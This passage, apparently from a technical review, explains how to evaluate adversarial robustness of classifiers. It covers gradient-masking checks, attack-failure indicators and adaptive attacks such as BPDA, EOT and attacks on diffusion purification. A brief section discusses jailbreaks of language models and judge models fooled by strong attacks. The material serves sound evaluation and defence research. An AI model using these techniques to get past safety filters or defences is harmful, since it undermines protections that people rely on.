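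The count is also correct only if no allowed perturbation changes an image's true class. RobustBench relies on customary budgets to ensure this, but nobody checks every attacked image. If an attack changes a blurry photograph of a cat until people can no longer tell what it shows, the suite still counts any answer other than "cat" as an error. A score of 100% may therefore not be a sensible target at these budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, raised this problem in their 2024 paper, which Habibi and colleagues cite for the argument that more computation alone is unlikely to bring adversarial training up to human robustness.

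A successful attack is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that research on image classifiers had a precise question to answer: can a change of at most 8/255 per pixel cause a wrong answer? A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, succeeds if the output is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Jailbreaks also have no natural perturbation budget, because a model should not produce harmful output whatever the prompt.

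The search for attacks is also harder because text consists of discrete symbols, which makes gradients a poor guide. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Automated attacks outperformed people on image classifiers. A low success rate for an automated jailbreak attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD run.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, which adds a source of error. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A strong attack may also cause the judge to label a harmful output safe. A defence that used the same judge to filter its outputs would get a perfect score, even if the judge missed harmful ones. Companies also update many of their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable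 to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress. A 2026 conference paper with almost the same abstract has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Researchers can still ask precise questions about language models, but they may learn little about harm from the answers. For instance, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* applies its version of AutoAttack to the numbers that represent each piece of text inside a model, and counts how often the model still predicts the next piece correctly. This gives a well-defined accuracy, but someone who can only type prompts can't make arbitrary changes to those numbers.

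## How to tell that an attack has failed

Even a carefully reported robust accuracy can be far too high if the attack was poor. An evaluator can often detect this without knowing the true figure. With a perfect attack, an unlimited perturbation budget would bring accuracy to zero, a larger budget would never raise accuracy, and no other search would find an adversarial example for an image on which the attack had failed. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the attack has missed adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues collected most of the basic checks, which take much less work than designing a new attack.

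### Changing the attack's settings

A sensible first check is to run the attack on the same network without its defence. If the attack can't break that network, the likely cause is a bug or a bad setting, and the other checks can wait.

The next test is to remove the limit on the perturbation budget. Accuracy must then fall to zero, or the attack has failed. With pixels between 0 and 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all those grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10%. The step size has to grow with the budget, or the attack will never reach the larger perturbations the budget allows.

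The evaluator then plots accuracy against the budget for a fixed set of images. Any rise in accuracy as the budget grows proves that the attack failed at some budget, as the cross-entropy attack did on the ballot classifiers. A flat curve is nearly as suspicious. In *Keep It Real*, a ResNet-50 classifies each photograph after a compressor called Hyperprior has compressed and rebuilt it. Its accuracy was 79.20% without an attack, and under PGD with 400 steps it was 78.92% at a budget of 4/255, 79.18% at 8/255 and 77.84% at 16/255.

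Testers can force the curve to fall by reusing each successful perturbation at larger budgets. This tightens the bound but hides the failures that the check should reveal. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of models that use quantum attention, reports the combined curve but also keeps the separate runs, so these failures stay visible. The combined curve passed in all 50 cases, as its construction guarantees, but only 35 of the 40 distinct sets of separate PGD runs passed.

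More steps and more restarts should change little. *Keep It Real* also tested a compressor called CRDR, which has a setting for how realistic the rebuilt image looks. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy on 5,000 images depended heavily on the number of PGD steps:

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 19.86 points |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 13.92 points |
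| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 12.60 points |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 12.24 points |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 11.54 points |

Ten attack steps were clearly too few and exaggerated the benefit of realism. The paper still uses a ten-step attack to compare high-realism CRDR (35.88%) with an adversarially trained network (33.20%). Without a longer attack on both, that lead is weak evidence of greater robustness.

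When accuracy stops falling, the attack has done about as well as it can with its current loss, but that loss may be the wrong one. Against the adversarial interpolation defense, for example, extra steps and restarts barely helped PGD, although other attacks found many more errors. An iterative attack should also find more errors than a single-step attack such as FGSM. If it finds fewer, the later gradients point in poor directions or the step size is wrong.

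### Searches that do not follow the gradient

A white-box attack should break more images than one that sees only the classifier's outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this image by image, since an average can hide a few images that only the gradient-free attack breaks. They also recommend using different kinds of attack, because two versions of PGD will usually fail together.

Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, is a random search. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes the l-infinity version, which first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full budget in every colour channel. It then picks a square at random, shifts the colours inside it to one edge of the budget or the other, and keeps the change if the margin falls. Each attempt takes one query, meaning one run of the classifier. Square-shaped changes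 have an especially strong effect on convolutional networks. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports that the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average on ImageNet than the best earlier l-infinity attack.

Even so, Square misses many errors. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images, accuracy was seven points higher under Square than under the full AutoAttack suite. A gradient attack could therefore miss errors on several per cent of the images and still find more than Square does.

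SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores and then descends as usual. The attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and evaluates a loss f on both sides of the current point. Its estimate for input number j is

g_j = v_j [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h,

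where h is the size of the probe. If f is linear with weights w, this equals w_j plus a random sum of all the other weights. The random part averages to zero over many draws, but for a single draw it is much larger than w_j.

If a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers and all the weights have the same size, an estimate from 128 random vectors has the right sign for about 58% of the inputs. A step using these signs lowers f by about 16% as much as a step with the exact gradient. Each step takes 256 queries, so 100 steps take 25,600 queries per image. SPSA can work despite small bumps and jumps in the loss, because it measures the change over a distance of h instead of at a single point. However, it has many settings that are hard to tune, according to Carlini and colleagues. The 2018 paper also tried two other gradient-free optimisers and describes the choice as fairly unimportant, since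 an adversarial example is valid whichever optimiser finds it.

Both attacks need scores, so a defence that rounds its scores or reports only the winning class can stop them by accident. Decision-based attacks use only the label, so a defence can do less to block them. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and makes random moves along the decision boundary towards the original, rejecting any move that makes the classification correct again. Carlini and colleagues report that its perturbations are often about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but that it needs many more queries. Later versions are much faster. Mahmood and Rathbun cite one, SurFree, that can produce an adversarial example in 500 queries or fewer, although such a short search may not find a perturbation small enough to meet a tight limit.

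Randomised classifiers are the main case where all these methods can fail. The search compares outputs before and after a small change to the input, and the randomness can easily affect the outputs more than the change does.

A transfer attack makes adversarial examples for a substitute model and then tries them on the defended model, so it doesn't query the defended model during the search. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible and modifying each example until the substitute misclassifies it with high confidence. Examples that barely cross the substitute's decision boundary often fail on other models. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, since the two models may simply have different weaknesses.

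Random sampling is the simplest cross-check. If it finds an error that the attack missed, the attack has failed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. That many draws have a 95% chance of finding an error if 0.03% of the allowed perturbations cause one, but less than a 10% chance if only 0.001% do. Finding no errors therefore rules out only fairly large adversarial regions. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) recommends starting with large perturbations and, after each success, sampling only smaller ones.

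### When two attacks disagree

For Hyperprior at 4/255, white-box PGD left accuracy at 78.84%, while PGD examples made for the classifier alone, without any knowledge of the compressor, reduced it to 48.76%. Using the gradient through the compressor therefore made the attack weaker than ignoring the compressor.

Smaller gaps between the results of different attacks are better evidence of a weakness in the attack than in the model. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy by at least two percentage points more than any gradient attack in AutoAttack, but the network is still far more robust than an undefended one.

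A growing gap between the results of two attacks can also show that the weaker one is failing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* adds a module that rescales a network's internal activations. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the module raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 47.51% to 57.01%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%. The gap between the two attacks tripled, from 3.2 points to 9.7, so PGD missed many more errors with the module than without it. The module may still improve robustness, but by less than the PGD result suggests.

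*Auto-ART* (2026) automates this kind of screening by combining the gap between white-box and black-box attacks with two other signals, which worked better than using any one signal alone. The paper reports gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screen missed.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for symptoms. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes a more active test that gives the attack a problem with a known answer. For each test image, it works as follows:

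1. Sample random points well inside the budget and others on its edge.
2. Keep all the network's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the inner points from the edge points.
3. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class classifier.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one. The test skips images for which perfect separation is impossible. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the rest. If it doesn't do much better than a random search with about as many tries, the test was too easy.

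The paper applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. All 13 evaluations had overestimated robustness, and 11 failed the test. For one defence that nobody had broken, the original attack found the planted errors on only 4% of images. The evaluation code had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. With this fixed and the number of PGD steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score on the test. The same attack then cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

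Another defence used a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, but its designers tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. To catch this mistake, the paper added an inverted test, in which the attack must find misclassified inputs that the detector rejects. The designers' attack failed both the original test and the inverted one. An attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together scored 99% on the test and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

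Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One attacked the class that the network had predicted instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because its two-class classifier is always correct before the attack. The test had little power for the other evaluation, because even random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Conversely, four improved attacks failed the test but still broke the defences they targeted, since an attack can refute a robustness claim even when it is far from optimal.

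### Six indicators and their remedies

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but usually not what. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that most checklist tests give only a yes or no and reveal little about the loss surface, and proposes measuring the degree of masking instead. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, link each warning sign to a specific repair:

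| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but ends on a harmless point | Return the best point found |
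| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Change the step size or add steps |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the model under attack but not the full defence | Attack the full defence with a suitable loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

The evaluators check the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, since either problem would waste the computation. After the run, they check the next three, apply the remedy for any problem they find, and repeat the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of the indicators is present, they remove the limit on perturbation size for ten images.

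Silent success, in which an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it, turned out to be a common bug. The PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. AutoAttack had a related problem in that it returned the original image when it found no adversarial example. This invalidates a transfer test because the target model is never given the perturbed image.

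Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defences on 100 images each, with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also ran APGD with two losses to see whether an automatic attack could replace the diagnosis:

| Defence | Main problem in the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
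| k-winners-take-all | Very noisy loss | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Random changes to the image | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Tiny gradients, too few steps | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Tiny gradients, search stuck in the rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

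Neither version of APGD was reliable on its own. The version with the cross-entropy loss failed on distillation, and the version with the DLR loss failed on the fifth defence, a set of detectors of which this test used one. On deep neural rejection, many inputs give nearly equal scores, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes tiny and the loss saturates. Transfer tests can also be very misleading. APGD could not run through the JPEG compression, so Pintor and colleagues transferred its examples from the undefended network, and accuracy stayed above 50% although the true figure was at most 1%.

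Repairing the attacks took some judgement and computation. For k-winners-take-all, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 random points, and two indicators still signalled failure on a few images. One check is not enough. The original attack on input transformations, for example, succeeded on all ten images with the budget removed, but at the normal budget it left accuracy at 32% instead of 0%.

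An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one set off no indicators. Six other robust models did, because APGD failed on between two and ten of the ten images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for at least one model, the network trained with extra unlabelled images. Two kinds of gradient attack in AutoAttack give robust accuracies for it that agree to within 0.6 points, and both are at least six points lower than Square's. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255, so the indicator is a reason to investigate an evaluation but doesn't measure its error.

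### Looking at the gradient and the attack's path

Another way to check whether a gradient is useful is to replace it with noise, as *Keep It Real* did for the compressor Hyperprior. At a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy was 78.92% when the attack used the compressor's real gradient and 79.22% when it used a random vector instead. An attack using the gradient of a second network, trained to imitate the compressor, cut accuracy to 0.98%. The noise test detects only nearly worthless gradients, because an attack whose gradient points in roughly the right direction will do better than noise but may still miss many errors.

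Testers can also compare the gradient with the slope of the loss. For a direction v of length 1 and a small distance h, the two should agree:

v · ∇J(x) ≈ [J(x + hv) − J(x − hv)] / 2h.

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used this check on their defence, which passes photographs through a random choice of small trained filters. They tried ten random directions per image and three values of h. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, so they concluded that the defence does not mask its gradients.

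The mismatch of about 0.004 doesn't show that the gradient was computed correctly, because a computed gradient of exactly zero would have given about the same mismatch. The median length of the gradient was 1.67, but a random direction is almost perpendicular to it. For a standard photograph with 150,528 input numbers, the typical slope in a random direction is only about 1.67/388, or 0.004, where 388 is the square root of the number of inputs. Measuring the slope along the gradient itself, where it should be about 1.67, would be a far better test.

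Comparing the gradient with a measured slope can also miss a problem if the distance h is too short. If a classifier rounds its inputs, its gradient is zero, and the measured slope is usually also zero when h doesn't reach the next jump. The two then agree, although neither helps an attacker. A probe about as long as one of the attack's own steps would expose the problem.

Plots of the loss around an image need the same care. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* shows a surface full of spikes and local minima. Holding the defence's random choices fixed made the surface much smoother, but a large local minimum remained, so randomness was only part of the problem. The designers would have seen from such a plot that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. Guesmi and Shafique's plot is smooth and nearly flat, but it extends at most 0.017 from the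 image in l2 distance. Their l-infinity budget of 4/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to about 6.1, so the plot covers less than 0.3% of that distance.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. At a test budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, but their average loss curves were similar and ended only 0.052 apart. Gradient alignment, here the cosine between gradients at successive steps, was higher at the first step for the weaker network, averaging 0.758 compared with 0.198 for the stronger one, so high alignment was not a sign of robustness in this comparison. Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks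 most clearly.

But Durgule's analysis uses attacks recorded at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. The networks are about equally robust at that budget, so one would expect their loss curves to be similar. The number of steps before a network fails can't distinguish them much there either, since about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly under even a stronger attack with restarts. Both networks differ more clearly from the ordinary network, which usually failed at the first step. The alignment result is more useful, because it shows that a network can be robust even when the attack's direction changes sharply from step to step.

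### A defence that passes the checklist

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* listed five signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, random sampling finds adversarial examples, and raising a limit on that size doesn't help the attacker. It warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight later papers that treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound.

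Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, and attacked them using ten PGD steps and five restarts. They then repeated the attack with each gradient averaged over 25 random draws:

| Where the noise goes | No attack | PGD | PGD, averaged gradients |
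|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| Weights, one noise level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, one per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, one per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Layer outputs, one per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Layer outputs, one per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

Under plain PGD, the noise seemed to add between 4 and 12 points of robust accuracy. With averaged gradients, every noisy network did worse than the one without noise. A transformer network showed a smaller reversal. At 4/255, one version's accuracy rose from 27.24% to 31.07% under plain PGD and fell to 25.90% when the attack averaged five draws.

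Popovic and colleagues rely on the designers' paper for the claim that the defence passes all five checks, and do not report running the full checklist on their own networks. Their results confirm the first check, since PGD beat FGSM on every noisy network. The other checks might not help, because the checklist detects attacks that break down and the noise only weakens this one. Each gradient becomes less accurate but remains useful, so the attack still improves with more steps and a larger budget. The black-box comparison is weakest for randomised models, because existing gradient-free attacks do badly on them.

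An attack that found every adversarial example would pass all the basic checks, so failing one shows that an attack has missed some. An attack can also miss some and still pass, because the checks compare one search with another and can't detect examples that every search misses. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but concede that this may not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues offer a much longer list, but say that there are probably completely ineffective defences that satisfy all of it. They advise evaluators to ask why a particular defence might stop an existing attack, and then to build an attack that it wouldn't stop.

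## Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs for a particular defence, knowing exactly how that defence works. If part of the defence has no useful derivative, the evaluator uses the derivative of a similar smooth function instead. If the defence is random, the evaluator averages its gradient over many runs. With these repairs, ordinary PGD is often enough, provided that the loss reflects the attacker's goal.

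### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

An attack computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the classifier on the input. The backward pass works from the output back to the input, multiplying the derivatives of the classifier's components. If any component has a derivative of zero, the whole product is zero.

Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced, keeps the real defence on the forward pass and changes only the backward one. Take a layer r that rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 and passes the result to an ordinary classifier with margin M. The derivative of r is zero between its jumps. But r(x) is never more than 0.05 away from x, so the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is a reasonable stand-in. Its derivative is 1, which gives

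∇[M(r(x))] ≈ ∇M(u), evaluated at u = r(x).

Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Round the current input and run the classifier on the rounded version.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the rounded input.
3. Use that gradient to move the unrounded input.

Suppose the input is a single pixel with value 0.52, the margin is 1.05 − 2u², and each step moves the pixel by 0.04:

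| Step | Pixel x | Rounded r(x) | Margin | True gradient | Stand-in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0 | −2.8 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.8 | −0.23 | 0 | −3.2 |

The true gradient never gives the attack a direction, but following the stand-in gradient produces an error in six steps. The attack has to keep track of the unrounded value because steps 2, 3 and 5 don't change the rounded one. If it continued from the rounded value, a step of 0.04 from 0.6 would round back to 0.6 every time.

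The forward pass needs the real rounding layer because the attack has to fool the real defence. Without rounding, this classifier errs above about 0.725, but with rounding it stays correct up to 0.75. An attack that dropped the layer could therefore stop too early. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the stand-in on both passes, the attack on PixelDefend became completely ineffective and the attack on thermometer encoding became many times weaker.

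The stand-in can be any differentiable function that stays close to the component it replaces. Its gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, though more steps may not help if the stand-in is a poor match. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares defences that clean up an image before classifying it. Blurring filters and JPEG compression leave a clean image almost unchanged, so the identity function works fairly well as a stand-in. Defences based on diffusion models make larger changes even to clean images, and BPDA with the identity is much less effective against them.

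Attackers can differentiate some defences directly, without a stand-in. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked a defence that compresses each image with a Fourier transform and rebuilds it. Every operation was differentiable, so they only had to rewrite the code in a library that computes derivatives automatically. An existing attack then fooled the defended classifier by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended classifier.

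Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a change of variable to attack defences that run a long search on each input. If the search g always returns an image from some set, the attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then optimise z without differentiating through the search. This works only if the real search leaves those images unchanged, and Defense-GAN's imperfect search often changed them.

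### Averaging over the defence's random choices

A random defence applies a different transformation t to the input each time it runs. An attacker who doesn't know which one will come next should lower the average margin over all of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[M(t(x))] = E[∇M(t(x))].

Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the right-hand side. At each step, the attack draws n transformations, computes the gradient through each one and updates the input using the mean gradient.

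The number of draws matters a lot. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. The mean of n draws then has a standard deviation of 10/√n:

| Draws | Standard deviation of the mean | Chance of the right sign | Progress per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54% | 8% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 98% | 95% |

The last column compares the step with one that uses the exact gradient, assuming that all pixels have the same gradient and noise and that the margin is linear. With one draw, 54% of the pixels move in the right direction, but the other 46% cancel most of their effect. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of draws needed for the same accuracy. A hundred PGD steps with 400 draws each take 40,000 gradient computations per image.

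Attacks on ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues studied, need both repairs. The defence deletes a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, using a method that has no convenient derivative. Its designers attacked it with BPDA and random restarts, which left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Restarts don't work as well as averaging, because each new run follows gradients that are just as noisy. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients over 40 random draws at every step, accuracy fell to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, it fell from 50% to 32%, whereas adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40%. The attack used in training was probably too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

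When a defence averages a classifier's outputs over altered copies of the input, an attack has to include that averaging in each gradient it computes. A defence called Mixup Inference blends the input with other images and averages the classifier's logits over the blends. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging the perturbations from several failed attacks rarely produces one that works. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed each gradient through the defence's blending and averaging, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the classifier without the defence.

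Averaging gradients can help against a deterministic defence too. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so its loss jumps with almost every small change to the image. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current input. The attack reduced accuracy from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version. It took 100 steps, or two million gradient computations, per image.

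### Finding what the defence relies on

By 2020, designers knew they were supposed to test their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all with some kind of adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one using techniques that were already well known. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own.

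"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes a method that starts with reading the defence's paper and code for reasons why the original attack might have failed. The attacker then identifies the component that the defence depends on most, writes a loss that targets it, and optimises that loss with a method as close as possible to plain gradient descent. If the attack fails, the attacker looks for the cause, which is easier to find when the attack is simple, then revises the loss and tries again.

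One defence, based on error-correcting codes, gives each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The classifier outputs the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. If an attack flips a few of the predicted digits, the right codeword may still be the closest. The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

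They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. Tramèr and colleagues took accuracy this high as evidence of gradient masking, although the designers had cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against it. Tramèr's group looked for the cause in the code. The code passed each network's raw output through a sigmoid, which squashes it to between 0 and 1, and then took a logarithm. It applied an exponential to compute class probabilities and took another logarithm for the attack's loss. In exact arithmetic the exponential cancels one of the logarithms, but in 32-bit arithmetic rounding can erase the gradient in such a chain, just as it can with large logits.

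Tramèr and colleagues repaired the attack by removing the sigmoids and the unnecessary logarithm and replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss. This alone brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and kept any adversarial example found during the search. None of these changes involved the error-correcting codes, which turned out to contribute very little to robustness.

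Other defences needed a new loss. Raising a good loss always brings the attack closer to success, a property Tramèr and colleagues call consistency. One defence trains a detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector scores highest. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the true class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1, adding 5 to every score raises this loss from 1 to 6 without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class and raised its score relative to the highest of the others. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

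An attack that uses EOT can still fail if it optimises the wrong loss. *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence, adds noise to the input and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. It can detect both PGD examples, which tend to have abnormally high confidence, and minimum-norm examples, which tend to be so close to the boundary that noise easily changes the answer. Its designers had combined PGD with EOT, but this still pushed confidence too high. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits match those of a real image from another class. With EOT applied to this loss, the attack always fooled the classifier and the defence detected none of the examples, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%.

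Adding terms to a loss can make an attack worse. One detector checks that an input is stable under noise and reasonably close to a decision boundary. To test it, its designers used an attack that combined four terms in one loss to satisfy all the conditions at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead started from a high-confidence adversarial example and used binary search along the line back to the original image to find a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, with no detections.

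### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification shows how hard it can be to carry out these repairs correctly. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. To purify an image x, the defence first adds Gaussian noise:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α is between 0 and 1. It then removes the noise step by step and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The hope is that the noise drowns out the adversarial perturbation and that the model rebuilds a natural image of the right class. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. In tests that *ADBM* (2024) reports, raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and cut accuracy without an attack from 92.38% to 87.89%.

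The best-known version, DiffPure, dates from 2022. An attacker can in principle compute a gradient through all its steps, but standard software stores the intermediate results of every step, and a hundred runs of a large network need far too much memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which avoids the storage by solving a second equation backwards in time. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

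Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate. They removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fitted into memory. The attack used this shortened process only to compute gradients, and the full defence still judged the result. The following accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and GDMP is a purifier that also uses the original input to guide the denoising:

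| Defence | Gradient used in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 81.45% |
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% |
| GDMP | Surrogate | 24.06% |

More than 27 percentage points of DiffPure's apparent robustness came from a poor gradient. The choice of attack also mattered. With the surrogate, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, but 46.84%, the figure in the table, under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on these defences to memory cost, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also uses PGD, and reports that the version of AutoAttack for random classifiers was sometimes weaker on these defences than the standard version.

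Checkpointing avoids the approximation. The attack saves only the image after each denoising step. On the way back it recomputes one step at a time, takes that step's derivative and discards the rest. This needs little memory but requires running each step again. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined existing implementations and found errors in all of them:

- The attacks averaged too few random draws, partly because the code purified them one at a time.
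- Rounding made the recomputed steps use slightly different times from the original ones.
- Some recomputed steps could use new random noise, which matters for guided purifiers whose guidance is itself random.
- For guided purifiers, the code ignored the part of the gradient that runs through the guidance.

The last error explains the most extreme result. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so ignoring the guidance leaves no meaningful gradient. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. When the attack included the missing gradient, a majority vote over 128 purifications classified only 25.78% of images correctly.

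For DiffPure, the effect of better gradients alone is less clear. Kassis and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 48.05%, compared with an earlier 62.11%, both measured with a single purification of each attacked image. But Lee and Kim had already reduced it to 46.84% using the surrogate. The two studies used different attacks, numbers of steps and test images, and the 48.05% figure, based on 256 images, has a standard error of about 3 points. These results are therefore no evidence that exact gradients beat the surrogate, although they clearly beat the faulty versions.

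### How many tries does the attacker get?

The rest of the fall in DiffPure's robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts an error. A single purification is a noisy test because the same image can be classified correctly once and misclassified the next time. Suppose an adversarial image fools the defence in 10% of purifications. It has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only about a 0.01% chance of succeeding if the defence takes a majority vote over ten purifications.

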